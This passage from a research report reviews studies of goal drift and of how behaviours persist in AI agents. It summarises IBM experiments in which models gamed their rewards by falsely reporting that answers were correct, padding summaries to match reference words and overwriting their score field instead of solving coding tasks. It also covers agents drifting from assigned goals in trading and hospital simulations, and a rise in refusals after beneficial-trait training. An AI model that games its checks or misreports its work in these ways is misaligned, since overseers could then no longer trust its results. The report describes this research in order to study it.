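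There is less evidence on how goals spread. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that initially aligned agents moved towards breaking rules when this was repeatedly rewarded, and that successful violations spread quickly through groups whose agents imitated each other's strategies. This supports part of the argument about spreading, but it is not a test of whether values pass through a shared memory.

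### Exploits that carry over to new tasks

The experiment on writing style was one of four "vulnerability games", training environments with a deliberate loophole, that IBM Research presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. In another game, models answered questions and reported whether their own answers were correct. When checks were rare, they learned to report that their answers were correct whether or not they were. A summarising task rewarded models for using the same words as a reference text, so they produced summaries that scored well but were less useful. In a coding task, models changed the field that held their score instead of solving the problem.

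IBM Research presents these as flaws in the environment that can cause problems even if the reward is correct. That description fits the writing-style game best. The rest rewarded models for something other than what the designers wanted, which this report calls reward misspecification.

The exploits also carried over, which matters more for learning after release. Models that had learned one exploit could generally use it on new tasks or discover others faster, and "student" models trained on a cheating model's outputs cheated more themselves. The cheating often grew alongside real improvements, so a developer who looked only at performance could miss it. These results come from training, but an agent that learns after release would meet environments with accidental loopholes that nobody was looking for.

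### Does a goal survive a long task?

A long task might also make an agent lose its goal, even if the agent learns nothing permanent. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. They instructed an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal, but never a direct order to switch. If an agent put 80% of its budget into shares that fitted its assigned goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

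All four models drifted, scoring from 0.51 to 0.93 over 20 runs each when given plain instructions to maximise profits. Telling them forcefully that this was their only goal reduced the drift significantly, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Agents also drifted more after spending a long time on a temporary goal. The researchers found signs that agents increasingly continued patterns in their own history as it grew longer.

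Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and more explicit instructions, running each model ten times. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, which they included for comparison, the models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several newer models continued in the wrong direction, although their instructions still stated the right goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this inherited drift across the trading experiments.

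Some of these failures are hard to classify. After the longest simulations, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the inherited shares that conflicted with it. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing shares, but it could equally be a lapse in carrying out the right goal.

In a second environment, the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room, while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered better there from a drifted history. But the drift score measures obedience to the stated goal, so a model could score worse here by acting on better values. The results therefore show whether a model keeps following its instructions under pressure, not whether its goal is good. They also suggest restarting the agent with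 its instructions and a clean history, a simple precaution that isn't available to the robot's team.

### Training that makes good behaviour persist

If bad habits can spread from one task to others, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wrote realistic conversations that called for 15 traits, such as honesty, caution and openness to correction, in 12 domains including health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computing power, but only on standard data.

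The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on three. In a stricter test, the added conversations were only about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and cheating at coding. The researchers found no significant gains when they used the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. The reward for good behaviour, and not just the choice of topics, therefore seems to have caused the improvement.

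The model refused more often, including in everyday conversations, where refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because it remained when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered. The improvement could also come from the model recognising tests. This is less likely, though not ruled out, because the model also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations that used data from real use.

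Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the behaviour persisted by telling both models to act as a bad medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both responded about equally well to instructions to be a careful adviser, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

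They also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell:

| Evaluation | Fall in a model with no reinforcement learning | Fall after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

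Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the one that had trained on beneficial traits. This is the closest the study comes to learning after release. The researchers acknowledge that the other model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so the protection might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test models that keep learning after release. Their models went through a single course of harmful fine-tuning, with no long series of user updates, no growing memory and no chance to revise their own goals. The researchers call for longer fine-tuning runs, stronger attacks and tests on other kinds of models. They also warn that training could entrench undesirable traits as well as good ones.
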